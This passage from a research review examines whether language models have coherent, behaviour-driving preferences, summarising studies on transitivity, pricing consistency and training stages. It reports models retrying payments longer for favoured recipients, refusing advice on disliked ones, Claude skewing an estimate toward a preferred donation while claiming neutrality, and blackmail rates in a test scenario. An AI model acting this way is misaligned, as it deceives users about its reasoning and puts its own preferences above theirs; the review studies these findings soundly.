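The majority choices form a cycle in both sets, but the averages rank A above B above C, which is clearly a measurement effect. Averaging cannot fully explain the rankings, however, because four models choosing at random would not have produced such similar ones. The models probably share a rough sense of which acts are worse. They may not be ranking principles at all, since human raters judged the physical-care examples more severe than the loyalty examples at every level.

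A model that followed coherence as a norm should have given the same verdict in both orders. It only had to treat the order as irrelevant, which doesn't require remembering earlier answers. The models' failure to do so is therefore stronger evidence against a norm than a preference cycle across three separate conversations is.

Choices about money look much more orderly. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose, without reasoning first, between investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. When one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve models preferred it in every test. For eleven of the models, at least 95.7 per cent of the triples that could have revealed a cycle were transitive; for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 85.7 per cent were. These figures combine both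 orders of presenting the options to cancel out any bias towards one position. A more neutral wording of the question lowered Qwen3 8B's figure from 95.7 to 90.1 per cent.

Larger models had little room to do better, since Llama 3.1 8B already reached 99.4 per cent. The task makes transitivity easy. Buchanan and Foster found that a simple formula,

value = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the aversion to risk, accounted for 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in the open models' preferences. Like the shopper who always buys the cheapest item, a model that applies one formula to every portfolio will avoid cycles without trying to. All the models had a positive β, so they were all averse to risk. They could have learned this rule from the many texts that recommend high returns and warn against risk. The result therefore fits an inherited ranking,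 or an inherited rule for making one, and gives no sign of a norm.

The models did worse on two other tests. When both portfolios were identical, most models nearly always picked the same letter. This is not really inconsistent, because someone who always takes the first of two identical portfolios loses nothing.

The other test added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than both of the others. This should not affect how the first two compare, but it did for every model. On a scale where 1 means no effect, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.122 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.920. A model would score 0.122 if the odds between the first two portfolios always changed by a factor of about 15. The effect on choices depends on the starting odds. If a portfolio is favored 1,000 to 1, raising the odds to 15,000 to 1 makes almost no difference. If it is favored 5 to 1, a change of the same size in the other direction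 reverses the preference, leaving the other portfolio favored 3 to 1. Buchanan and Foster report that the order of preference stayed relatively stable and that the test mainly changed the strength of preference.

The scale also gives lower scores to models with stronger preferences. When the researchers trained otherwise identical models to hold the same preferences four times as strongly, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.50. So Gemma's low score partly reflects how strong its preferences are. Still, a model following the norm could have identified the third portfolio as irrelevant, because all three appeared in the same prompt.

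Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to match a chosen level of risk aversion. They picked a value of β, calculated how strongly someone with that value would prefer one portfolio to another, and trained the model to reproduce those preferences. For example, suppose one portfolio has a return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, and another has a return of 12 and a standard deviation of 40. The second is worth more when β is 0.0001, which is close to ignoring risk (11.8 against 8.0), but the first is worth more when β is 0.0045 (7.3 against 4.2). After training to these two targets, the models' choices on new pairs implied values of 0.000087 and 0.00456, close to the values chosen.

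As with the simulated citizens' assembly, the training gave the model a ranking without teaching it to object to incoherence. It also did not automatically fix the other failures. After an earlier version of the training, aimed mainly at the risk attitude, the two models scored only 0.36 and 0.59 on the test with the inferior third portfolio. When Buchanan and Foster added direct penalties for this failure and several others, the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.80. But the more cautious model's transitivity fell from 99.9 to 95.8 per cent, even though one of the new penalties was for cycles. In this small model, at least, consistency seems to be a collection of separate habits rather than a single principle.

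### From rankings to amounts of money

A ranking shows which option is better but not by how much. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested how much better by asking six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to price flights, apartments and hotel rooms for a customer. Each question included the customer's own description of their priorities. For example, one customer mainly wanted a low fare, and another cared more about a short trip.

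The models estimated both the most the customer would pay for an item and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the customer indifferent between it and another. These estimates should be consistent. Suppose a model estimates that the customer would pay up to $300 for a flight that costs $220, and up to $400 for one that costs $360. The first flight would leave the customer $80 ahead and the second $40, so the first is the better deal by $40. When the model compares the two offers directly, its answer should therefore be that the second flight would have to be $40 cheaper to make the customer indifferent.

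The researchers asked each question 15 times and compared the averages. Depending on the model, the two kinds of answer differed by more than chance in 42 to 88 per cent of 48 comparisons, and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2 to 12.5 per cent. Repeating the questions would not remove these differences, since the averages themselves differ.

Answers to the direct question also conflicted with one another. The price change that takes a customer from offer A to offer C should equal the change from A to B plus the change from B to C. For Claude Opus 4.8, the two differed by more than chance in 69 per cent of 96 comparisons, compared with 6 per cent for Qwen 3.6 27B. Splitting a comparison into many small steps made the errors larger. GPT-OSS 120B's average error rose from 8 per cent of the price with two steps to 36 per cent with sixteen.

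Ford and colleagues then looked for the dollar values that best fitted all of a model's answers. The typical remaining error was 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent, or $104 to $247 a night, for hotels. The domains are hard to compare because the researchers could adjust 19 values to fit 38 averages for flights, but only 3 values to fit 23 averages for hotels.

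The number of statistically significant conflicts can mislead in another way. Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest, yet its hotel prices had the largest error. Its answers probably varied so much that the tests could not detect some conflicts.

The models seem fairly good at identifying which offer suits the customer, but they don't seem to base this on a stable dollar value. This would be expected if they had learned from text roughly which flights and rooms people prefer, along with separate ways of naming a price and comparing two offers. A model that followed coherence as a norm and had time to reason could have put a value on both flights before comparing them, and its answers to the two kinds of question would then have agreed.

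The study gives only indirect evidence about the models' own preferences, because the models were answering for someone else. People also give inconsistent prices, and without a human comparison the study can't show whether the models are less consistent than people.

### Why the results seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from using "coherent" for different conditions. Suppose a model picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent, and A over C 70 per cent. Its majority choices form a ranking, so it would pass the transitivity test for portfolios and the weakest test for moral judgements. It would fail strong stochastic transitivity, because 70 is less than 90, and its choices could not come from a mixture of rankings. Conversely, Goldstein's example with three 60 per cent preferences forms a cycle but fits a mixture of rankings.

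Consistency also depends on the subject of the questions. Two numbers describe a portfolio completely, and almost everyone agrees whether higher or lower is better for each. Religion, disloyalty and physical harm have no such common scale, so preference cycles like the ornament buyer's are more likely.

The original experiments also averaged over both positions, and most of their comparisons were easy. Neighbouring steps on a ladder, by contrast, differ so little that a small shift in how the model interprets the question can outweigh the improvement from one step to the next. A model could therefore have very few cycles among random outcomes and still fail a large share of its ladders.

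None of these studies shows that the original trend with scale was wrong. Each covers only a few models from any one developer, and none repeated the original count of cycles across a wide range of model sizes. But on the ladders, the strictest test, the standard GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller version and no better than Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024. Larger models produce fewer cycles, but their finer judgements do not seem to become equally consistent.

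## Behavioural tests: do models act on the preferences they state?

Someone who wants giraffes to survive will usually do something about it when she can, such as give money or work harder on a job that she thinks will help them. Most of the evidence about models so far consists only of their answers to questions about what they prefer.

Testing whether models act on their rankings can help show where the rankings came from. If training has turned a model into an agent that pursues the outcomes it ranks high, it should try harder when its work would bring one of them about. A model that has copied a ranking from text, or has only learned to keep its answers consistent, would have no such reason to try harder. Equal effort across causes would count against treating the ranking as a list of the model's goals, but it would not show that rewards played no part in shaping the model. Training rewards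 good work whether or not it brings about an outcome such as saving a giraffe, so a heavily rewarded model might work equally well for every cause.

### Offering models what they say they want

Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman ran the most direct test, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. Seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, first made forced choices within four groups of outcomes: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving different animals, and enacting different policies. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of held-out choices, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and group.

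Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For every comparison, the model wrote two entries, one for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

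More than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in a tie. Among the rest, the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. This is limited evidence that there is no advantage, because each combination had only about 140 decided comparisons and, after correction for testing 28 combinations, a win rate had to reach about 64 per cent to count as reliable. The overall average is better evidence, and it is compatible with an advantage of three or four percentage points but not with a large one.

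The same tasks and judges did detect other influences on quality.

| Difference between the two prompts | Average win rate of the first | Reliable in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, against low-ranked | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Urging the model to do its best, against no urging | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.), against "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
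| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% | – |

Urging made the essays 17 words longer on average, while a better outcome made them 0.3 words longer. The effect of a better outcome did not grow reliably with the difference in utility. The 10 per cent of pairs with the largest differences had the highest win rate, 57.3 per cent, but Ackerman attributes this to the policies alone in his post *Do LLMs have desires*. The models seem to have done worse work for policies they ranked low, rather than better work for those they ranked high. Five of the seven models ranked a nationwide abortion ban last, so this may be the same reluctance that the harmful outcomes produced.

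### Is a promise in a prompt a real incentive?

A commenter on Ackerman's post objected that the models can probably tell the scenario is fake. A person might also write an essay as usual if a stranger told her it would save a thousand lives. Ackerman replied that the harmful outcomes were presented in the same kind of prompt and did change the quality of the work. He added that the models seldom expressed suspicion in their written reasoning and much more often took the offer at face value.

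The first reply is weaker than it looks. Developers train models to hold back from harmful requests, so a mention of bioweapons could make a model hold back whether or not it believes anyone will build them. The result shows that the models responded to the sentence about the sponsor, but their written reasoning is better evidence of whether they believed it. The objection is also a problem for anyone who defends the fitted utilities as real goals, because the forced-choice questions were just as hypothetical. If models ignore outcomes they think will never happen, it is unclear why their choices between such outcomes should reveal their goals.

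Another commenter asked whether the models were already writing as well as they could. Evidently they weren't, since urging improved their work. But urging may simply tell a model that the user wants a longer and more elaborate text, and a model that just follows instructions would respond to that and ignore the sponsor. On standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, a similar prompt produced no improvement, and Ackerman concludes that models do their best on those by default. The experiment shows that the preferences models state have little or no influence on how well they write. It does not show that they have no preferences, since a conscientious translator also does equally good work for clients she likes and clients she doesn't.

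### Advice, refusals and work

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked for such influence in a wider range of behaviour. The team, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked five unnamed leading models to compare 72 possible recipients of donations and to rank 36 of them directly. The two methods gave nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

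When a user asked which of two recipients to give to, the models tended to recommend the one they preferred (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). They also tended to give preferred recipients more when dividing a hypothetical $100,000 (0.80 to 0.91). This is weak evidence that the models act on their preferences, because recommending a recipient is close to stating the preference again, as is naming a painting to save from a fire. The prompt also described the decision as "subjective", which may have led the models to rely on their own preferences.

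The refusals are more interesting because nobody had asked the models to express preferences that way. All five refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models also changed their stated reasons for refusing. They nearly always said the choice was a personal one for the user when they liked the recipient, but only 51 to 61 per cent of the time for the recipients they liked least. Still, training a model to be wary of controversial organisations could make it both rank them low and refuse to discuss them, without the ranking causing the refusal.

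Slama and colleagues then tested whether models work better for recipients they prefer. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages for a user who would donate the prize money to a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, two showed no effect, and one tended to be less accurate. Even in the model with the strongest correlation between preference and accuracy (0.64), accuracy rose only from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred. On longer tasks that required web searches or computer hacking, the team found no effect in any model, but it compared only ten recipients on 69 tasks and warns that it could have missed a small effect.

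Slama and colleagues offer two explanations. Training models to be helpful may suppress preferences that would otherwise affect their work, or the preferences may be shallow associations learned from text, strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but too weak to drive behaviour. If training suppresses the preferences, they should still affect behaviour wherever being helpful does not determine what to do.

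### Preferences where the instructions leave room

Models do seem to act on the preferences they state. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploratory experiment in which the researchers told models to send bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. The models tried more times for recipients they had separately said they liked. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about sixteen recipients, the lowest correlation could be chance. When the models could choose the recipient themselves, Claude and Gemini kept trying longer than for any recipient they were given. Gemini was still trying in 68 per cent of these runs when the researchers cut it off.

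The same study asked models to pick between two activities for a group of friends visiting Los Angeles who had asked for a completely random choice. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had rated higher in a separate conversation.

These results are the best evidence that stated preferences influence what models do. They need not conflict with the essay experiment. Training pushes a model towards a fairly clear standard for good translation, whoever benefits, but there is no such standard for how many times to retry a failed payment, so a mild preference for the recipient can affect the number of retries. If this explanation is right, the preferences work more like tie-breakers than goals.

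### Decisions that imply different values

Researchers can also infer what a model values from its decisions, without offering it anything, and compare that with what it says. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four models descriptions of patients and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out, or defer the decision. In separate prompts, each model estimated the probability that the patient was ill and said how bad each kind of mistake would be.

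Suppose that the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of illness is p, the expected penalty is 1 − p for diagnosing the illness and 4p for ruling it out. The best policy is to rule the illness out when p is below 12.5 per cent, diagnose it when p is above 50 per cent, and defer in between. Because these thresholds depend on the penalties, Yamin and colleagues could use a model's probabilities and decisions to estimate the penalties that best explained its choices.

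The estimated costs matched 61 to 82 per cent of each model's decisions, while the costs that the models stated matched 24 to 60 per cent. The gap was widest for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning when it stated its costs for the task in general (82 per cent against 24). Llama 4 Scout had almost no gap when it stated its costs for a particular patient (61 against 60). Part of the difference arises because Yamin and colleagues fitted the estimated costs to the same decisions used to test them. Some models also deferred nearly every time, which made their decisions easy to match. But the stated costs were systematically wrong, usually because the models exaggerated how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm.

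The penalties implied by the decisions were not stable either. The model deferred less when the prompt included its own earlier probability estimate, as though the penalty for deferring had risen. If its preferences were stable, a reminder of its own estimate would not have changed how often it deferred.

Models' stated probabilities match their behaviour much better than their stated preferences do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reconstructed the most capable models' responses to 16 different prompts with high accuracy by assuming a single underlying belief about each case, and the probabilities the models stated were fairly good measures of that belief. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models accepted or declined contracts roughly as a rational agent would, given the chances of success they reported. For preferences, *Jointly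 Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions to predict what they would do in the final round of several games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with. We would expect this difference between probabilities and preferences if training corrects beliefs, which can be false, more than it corrects values.

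### Another meaning of "incoherence"

A much-discussed study seems at first to contradict the finding that coherence grows with scale. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

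Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, has little to do with preference cycles, because a model that repeats the same cycle every time has no variance. Because it is a share, it can also rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.02 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.04, total error drops from 0.40 to 0.06, but error-incoherence rises from 25 to 67 per cent. It also can't be calculated without a correct answer, and there is none when a model chooses between a kayak and a horse.

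Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less systematic when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were similarly accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions may cause this, since a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. Hägele and colleagues also found that as models in the Qwen3 family grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may differ.

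In a discussion of the critical post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The results therefore neither support nor undermine the decline in preference cycles. They do provide limited evidence about behaviour, because a model that used its tasks to pursue some other goal should fail in a consistent direction, and on long tasks the failures are mostly inconsistent. But the tasks were exam questions and programming problems, which gave the model no opportunity to act on its preferences about giraffes or countries.

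### Why the gap counts against a governing norm

A ranking inherited from human text explains most of this behaviour fairly easily. A model that has learned which causes people admire will express that ranking when it gives advice, and may use it when it has to choose and has no other basis for choosing. But the ranking would give it no reason to write a better essay when a cause it ranks higher benefits. Training on outcomes can explain why the essay is good whoever benefits, but not why the model ranks giraffes above cockroaches.

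The idea that models learn a norm of consistency faces a different difficulty. People write often about hypocrisy and rarely about preference cycles, so a model that learned from them to avoid inconsistency should have learned not to say one thing and do another. Writing equally good essays for giraffes and cockroaches is not hypocritical. Stating one set of medical costs and deciding by another is closer to hypocrisy, but the models did so in separate conversations and could not compare the two.

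That excuse doesn't apply to another of Betley and colleagues' experiments. A user asked for the most accurate possible estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet. In one version, a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate was 40 million or less, and to a bad cause otherwise. In a summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved to ignore the bet and reached 54 million. It then revised the figure to 48 million, which it called its honest answer regardless of the framing, but kept revising until it reached 36 million. Claude models often behaved like this, while Qwen models tended to say openly that they were trying to get the donation to the good cause.

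Claude's resolution to ignore the bet and its shrinking estimates were both in its context, so forgetting cannot explain the conflict. A coherence norm strong enough to govern its conduct should have stopped the revisions or made it withdraw the claim to be ignoring the bet. There could still be a weaker norm that affects how a model describes its conduct more than the conduct itself.

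## Training experiments: which stage of training the consistency comes from

Testing a finished model cannot show which stage of training made its preferences consistent, because the model has been through all of them. Researchers can learn more by changing one stage and leaving the others alone. Several teams have done this since 2025, although most were studying something else, such as irrational biases, political opinions or false beliefs.

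### Biases that survive a change of instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked whether models get their irrational habits from pretraining or from the instruction data that developers use afterwards. They fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. Chance also affects training, so they ran each of the four combinations three times, with different random seeds.

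They then tested the models for 32 biases by comparing answers to pairs of prompts. One was anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number sway a judgement. One prompt asked how much to allocate to some purpose, and the other asked the same question after first asking whether the model intended to allocate more than 74 per cent. A model got a positive score if it allocated more after reading the number, as people tend to, and a negative score if it allocated less.

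Models with the same pretraining were more alike than models with the same instruction data. When the researchers grouped the models by pretraining, the average distance between models in different groups was 12 per cent larger than between models in the same group. The difference was 4 per cent when they grouped the models by instruction data and about 1 per cent when they grouped them at random. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

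The effect is modest, and the text may not be its only cause, because T5 and OLMo also differ in size and architecture. The fine-tuning also trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have kept each model close to its starting point. The Llama and Mistral results are less affected by both problems, since those models are the same size and had been fully fine-tuned. But the experiment swapped only instruction data, so it doesn't show what effect reinforcement learning would have had.

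People tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. On one test of this bias, T5 and OLMo both scored close to zero before fine-tuning. After their original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50, while OLMo scored −0.32, a bias in the opposite direction from people's. The models mostly kept these directions when fine-tuned on each other's data. So pretraining seems to have left each model with a disposition that fine-tuning brought out, but OLMo's can't be a simple copy of a human mistake.

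If most departures from rationality come from human text, a model would learn some of people's mistakes by predicting their choices, and instruction data would leave many of those mistakes in place. A norm of consistency need not come from text too. Tversky's students made cyclic choices but also said that preferences should be transitive, and a model could learn to make cyclic choices from text without learning to apply the norm of transitivity to itself. It might learn the norm from annotators, or never learn it. Itzhak and colleagues measured how biased models' answers were, but did not test whether a model would correct two answers that conflicted.

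### Preference coherence before and after post-training

Some evidence already suggests that preferences are orderly before post-training. Ajayi and colleagues found that the base version of GLM-4.5 responded to improvements about as reliably as finished models, and Song and colleagues found that base Llama models' answers fitted a mixture of transitive rankings. Neither study tested a model after each stage of its training.

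Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, come closer to doing so. They wanted to give models new beliefs without damaging them, and they treated a loss of preference coherence as a sign of damage. They asked models to choose between pairs from a list of 500 items and fitted the same random utility model as Mazeika's team. Then they averaged the quantity

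|2P(x ≻ y) − 1|

over pairs of items, where P is the fitted probability of choosing x over y. If a model chooses x 80 per cent of the time, the pair scores 0.6, or 60 on the scale of 0 to 100 that they report. They call the average μ-decisiveness.

A low score can have several causes. A model will score close to 0 if it answers at random or is indifferent between all the items. A model that firmly chooses A over B, B over C and C over A will also score 0 on those three, because the utilities that best fit its choices are equal.

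Post-training makes a large difference to this score. The official post-trained version of Qwen3-14B scored 65. Nutter and colleagues post-trained the base model on 200,000 examples of conversation, science and programming, without reinforcement learning, and their version scored 18. They had first trained it on some extra web pages, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. If pretraining alone determined how coherent a model's preferences look, the two versions should have scored similarly.

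Part of the gap is probably a measurement effect. On a standard instruction-following test, the researchers' version scored 45 per cent, while the official version scored 82 per cent with reasoning switched on. A model that often fails to do what the prompt asks will look indecisive even if it has a clear ranking. The base model's score is missing, and it would show whether the official post-training created the coherence or just made it easier to measure.

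More reinforcement learning does not guarantee a higher score. OLMo-3-32B has two versions with the same pretraining, one for conversation and one for explicit reasoning. The conversational version scored 61 and the reasoning version, which went through a long stage of reinforcement learning, scored 33. If rewarded tasks were the main source of coherence, the reasoning version should have done at least as well. However, Nutter and colleagues suspect that the reasoning version's special format distorted another of their tests, and it may have distorted this one too.

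### What damages coherence

A model can lose much of its decisiveness through training unrelated to consistency. For the research note *your model organisms might be fried*, a team at Arcadia Alignment tested model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. Most were much less decisive than the models they came from, even when they still did well on exams. The team's impression is that models have mostly coherent preferences up to the end of instruction tuning, and that further post-training may degrade them. One commenter thought the drop in decisiveness might reflect something real but found the other evidence of damage weak.

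Nutter and colleagues found that the damage depends on when the training happens. They trained Qwen3-14B on documents that presented false claims as true, such as that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They either trained the finished model directly or trained the base model and added the resulting parameter changes to the finished model, which they call grafting. To compare the methods fairly, they stopped the direct training once it had instilled the false beliefs about as well as grafting had.

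| | Belief in the false facts | μ-decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model, unchanged | 10 | 65 |
| Trained directly | 84 | 33 |
| Grafted | 82 | 60 |

So learning strange new facts did little harm to the model's preferences, as long as the training didn't disturb what post-training had added. Nutter and colleagues suggest that the model's coherence came from post-training. That fits the idea that the consistency belongs to the assistant character, since post-training creates that character and training directly on ordinary documents could weaken it. But direct training also made the model worse at science questions and at using tools, so the model may have become worse at answering prompts in general.

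Post-training also changes what models prefer. In *Value Drifts* (2025), a base model took a neutral position on immigration and the final model took a supportive one. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct became stronger when it learned from demonstrations and weaker when it then learned from comparisons between answers. They could predict much of the second change from the dataset alone, before training (a correlation of 0.74). These studies don't measure coherence, and a model could replace one consistent ranking of preferences with another. But they show that similar utilities in finished models need not all come from pretraining.

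The stages are also hard to separate because developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues that a reward model keeps some of the pretrained model's values. Human text can therefore influence a language model a second time, through the reward model's scores during reinforcement learning.

### How training can strengthen a majority

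If post-training makes choices more uniform, it could reduce preference cycles without teaching any norm. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied how this might happen. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. From these they built eleven training sets, in which the share of examples giving the first group's answer rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10.

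They trained three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B) on these sets in five ways. All five began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the given answers, and one stopped there. The other four added direct preference optimisation (DPO), group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both in either order. DPO raises the probability of a chosen answer relative to a rejected one. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares the rewards of several answers the model has produced.

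All five paths amplified the majority view in the training examples. If 70 per cent of the examples gave Democratic answers, for instance, the model sided with Democrats on more than 70 per cent of the questions where it sided with either group. The effect remained when the researchers used the models' full probabilities, so it was not only a result of always picking the most probable answer. The models also moved towards the majority on questions that the training had not covered, though less far.

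Amplification was weakest on the two paths that ended in GRPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO has little to learn from when nearly all of a model's sampled answers are the same, because they receive nearly the same reward. Models that reasoned before answering also amplified less, and their answers stayed close to the proportions in the training data.

The experiment did not measure preference cycles, but amplification would probably reduce them. In the earlier example, where authors split 80 to 20 between a ranking and its reverse, a model's randomly drawn answers formed a cycle 16 per cent of the time. If training raised the majority's share to 95 per cent, the rate would fall to under 5 per cent, even though the model had learned nothing about coherence.

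This works only when the majority's preferences are transitive. If three equally common authors have rankings that combine into a cycle, amplifying each two-thirds majority to 90 per cent would raise the rate of cycles from a third to 73 per cent. Amplification should therefore remove cycles on subjects where one ranking is common and create more where the majority preferences form a cycle. Researchers could test this by counting cycles on both kinds of subject before and after post-training.

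The weak effect of GRPO is some evidence against the view that reinforcement learning makes choices coherent by making them uniform. But GRPO in this experiment used opinion questions, and none of them made a model worse off for choosing in a circle (A over B, B over C, and C over A). We can therefore infer little from this result about long tasks where inconsistent choices waste time.

Preferences can also pass from one model to another. When Liu and colleagues trained small models on the outputs of larger ones, the small models picked up the larger ones' political leanings even though the outputs contained no explicit opinion questions. Two models may therefore have similar, consistent rankings because one learned them from the other, not directly from human text.

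### Do models have the ranking that people have?

If a model inherits its ranking from human text, that ranking should resemble people's own. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of about 2,900 Americans with those of GPT-5.4. In each question, the researchers presented two short biographies covering work, family, income, hobbies and death, and asked which life the reader would prefer. They varied details such as income and age at death at random. They tested the model before the human results were published, so its choices could not have been copied from them.

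GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person did. Two people who read the same pair of lives agreed 61 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.22. The correlation between a person's choices and the model's was 0.33 when the model answered directly and 0.36 when it reasoned first.

This doesn't mean that the model understands people better than they understand each other, because people's answers are noisy. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.49. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that a person answers at random some of the time and otherwise follows a stable preference. If people answer at random about 30 per cent of the time, the chance that they follow their preference on both occasions is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which matches the observed correlation. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 answers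 at random only 9 per cent of the time, or 6 per cent with reasoning.

After removing this noise, the researchers estimate that on average 80 per cent of people truly prefer one of the two lives and 20 per cent the other. If a model with GPT-5.4's level of noise always knew what the majority wanted, its correlation with a random person would be

0.70 × 0.91 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.38

The actual figure, 0.33, is close to that. They estimate that the model correctly infers the majority's preference in 86 per cent of pairs when it answers directly and 92 per cent when it reasons, each with a standard error of about 12 points.

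The model's choices are steadier than people's and follow what most people want, as would be expected if it had inherited a ranking from them with less noise and disagreement. Telling the model a respondent's age, family circumstances and attitudes did not noticeably improve its predictions, which suggests that it was relying on one common ranking.

The model matched people less closely on how much weight it gave each factor. Relative to income, it gave a long life about 45 per cent more weight than people did when it answered directly, and more than twice as much when it reasoned. The human estimate is too uncertain to rule out equal weights in the first case, but not in the second. Reasoning made the model better at predicting choices but worse at matching the human exchange rate between long life and income. It also changed the model's own exchange rate, which would have stayed the same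 if the model's values were stable. When it answered directly, GPT-5.4 also favoured whichever biography came second, while people slightly favoured the first, so that bias didn't come from these people's preferences.

The prompt told the model to choose as a human would, so the study mainly tests whether the model can predict human preferences, which may differ from its own. The study also used only post-trained models, because a base model may not answer such questions properly. So the results support the claim that text, with or without human feedback, gives models access to a human ranking, but they don't show at which stage of training a model starts to use that ranking as its own.

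### Can a model learn a norm from documents?

Training on text about how one ought to behave can change how a model behaves, as it must if consistency is a learned norm. Nutter and colleagues trained a base model on about 40,000 invented documents, including news articles and company messages, about an AI with an unusually strong concern for animal welfare. They mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text. They trained a second copy of the model on web text only, then gave both copies the same instruction training. On a scale of 0 to 100 for how strongly a model shows this concern, the first copy scored 46 and the second 29. The instruction data had not been designed to teach an interest in animals, so the difference came from the documents.

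A model can learn a norm from text and then follow it much less reliably after post-training. The same team examined versions of Nemotron Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, that other researchers had trained on documents setting out good values for an AI. Before any instruction training, the model trained on these documents never resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, while a comparison model did so 19 per cent of the time. After instruction training, the rates were 31.5 and 37 per cent respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. After reinforcement learning, they were 32.5 and 45 per cent.

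The documents about values also did not make the model's preferences more coherent. After instruction training, its decisiveness was 57, compared with 62 for the comparison model. The documents were not meant to teach consistency, so this result does not count against the idea that models learn consistency as a norm, but it does show that a model's values can improve without its preferences becoming more coherent.

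Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, show that the kind of text matters. They made six copies of a partly trained OLMo-2-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters, and trained each on a different final 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of pretraining text. They trained one copy on discussions of norms, including a published specification of how a model should behave. They trained another on harmful requests followed by unsafe draft answers and then criticism or revision of those drafts. Of the other four, they trained two on different kinds of web text, one on mathematics and one on synthetic educational material.

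All six copies then received the same instruction training and behaved almost identically afterwards. The differences appeared only in the next stage, when DPO made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Refusals fell by 32 percentage points in the copy trained on ordinary web text and by 24 points in the copy trained on the criticised drafts. Training on discussions of norms did little or nothing to reduce the fall.

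If this result carries over to consistency, general statements that people shouldn't contradict themselves may matter less than examples of someone finding and fixing a contradiction. A test after instruction training could also miss an influence of pretraining that shows up later. But refusing a request is a much simpler habit than checking one's preferences for cycles, and the effect almost disappeared when the researchers started from a model already trained on about 4 trillion tokens.

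### Training for consistency itself

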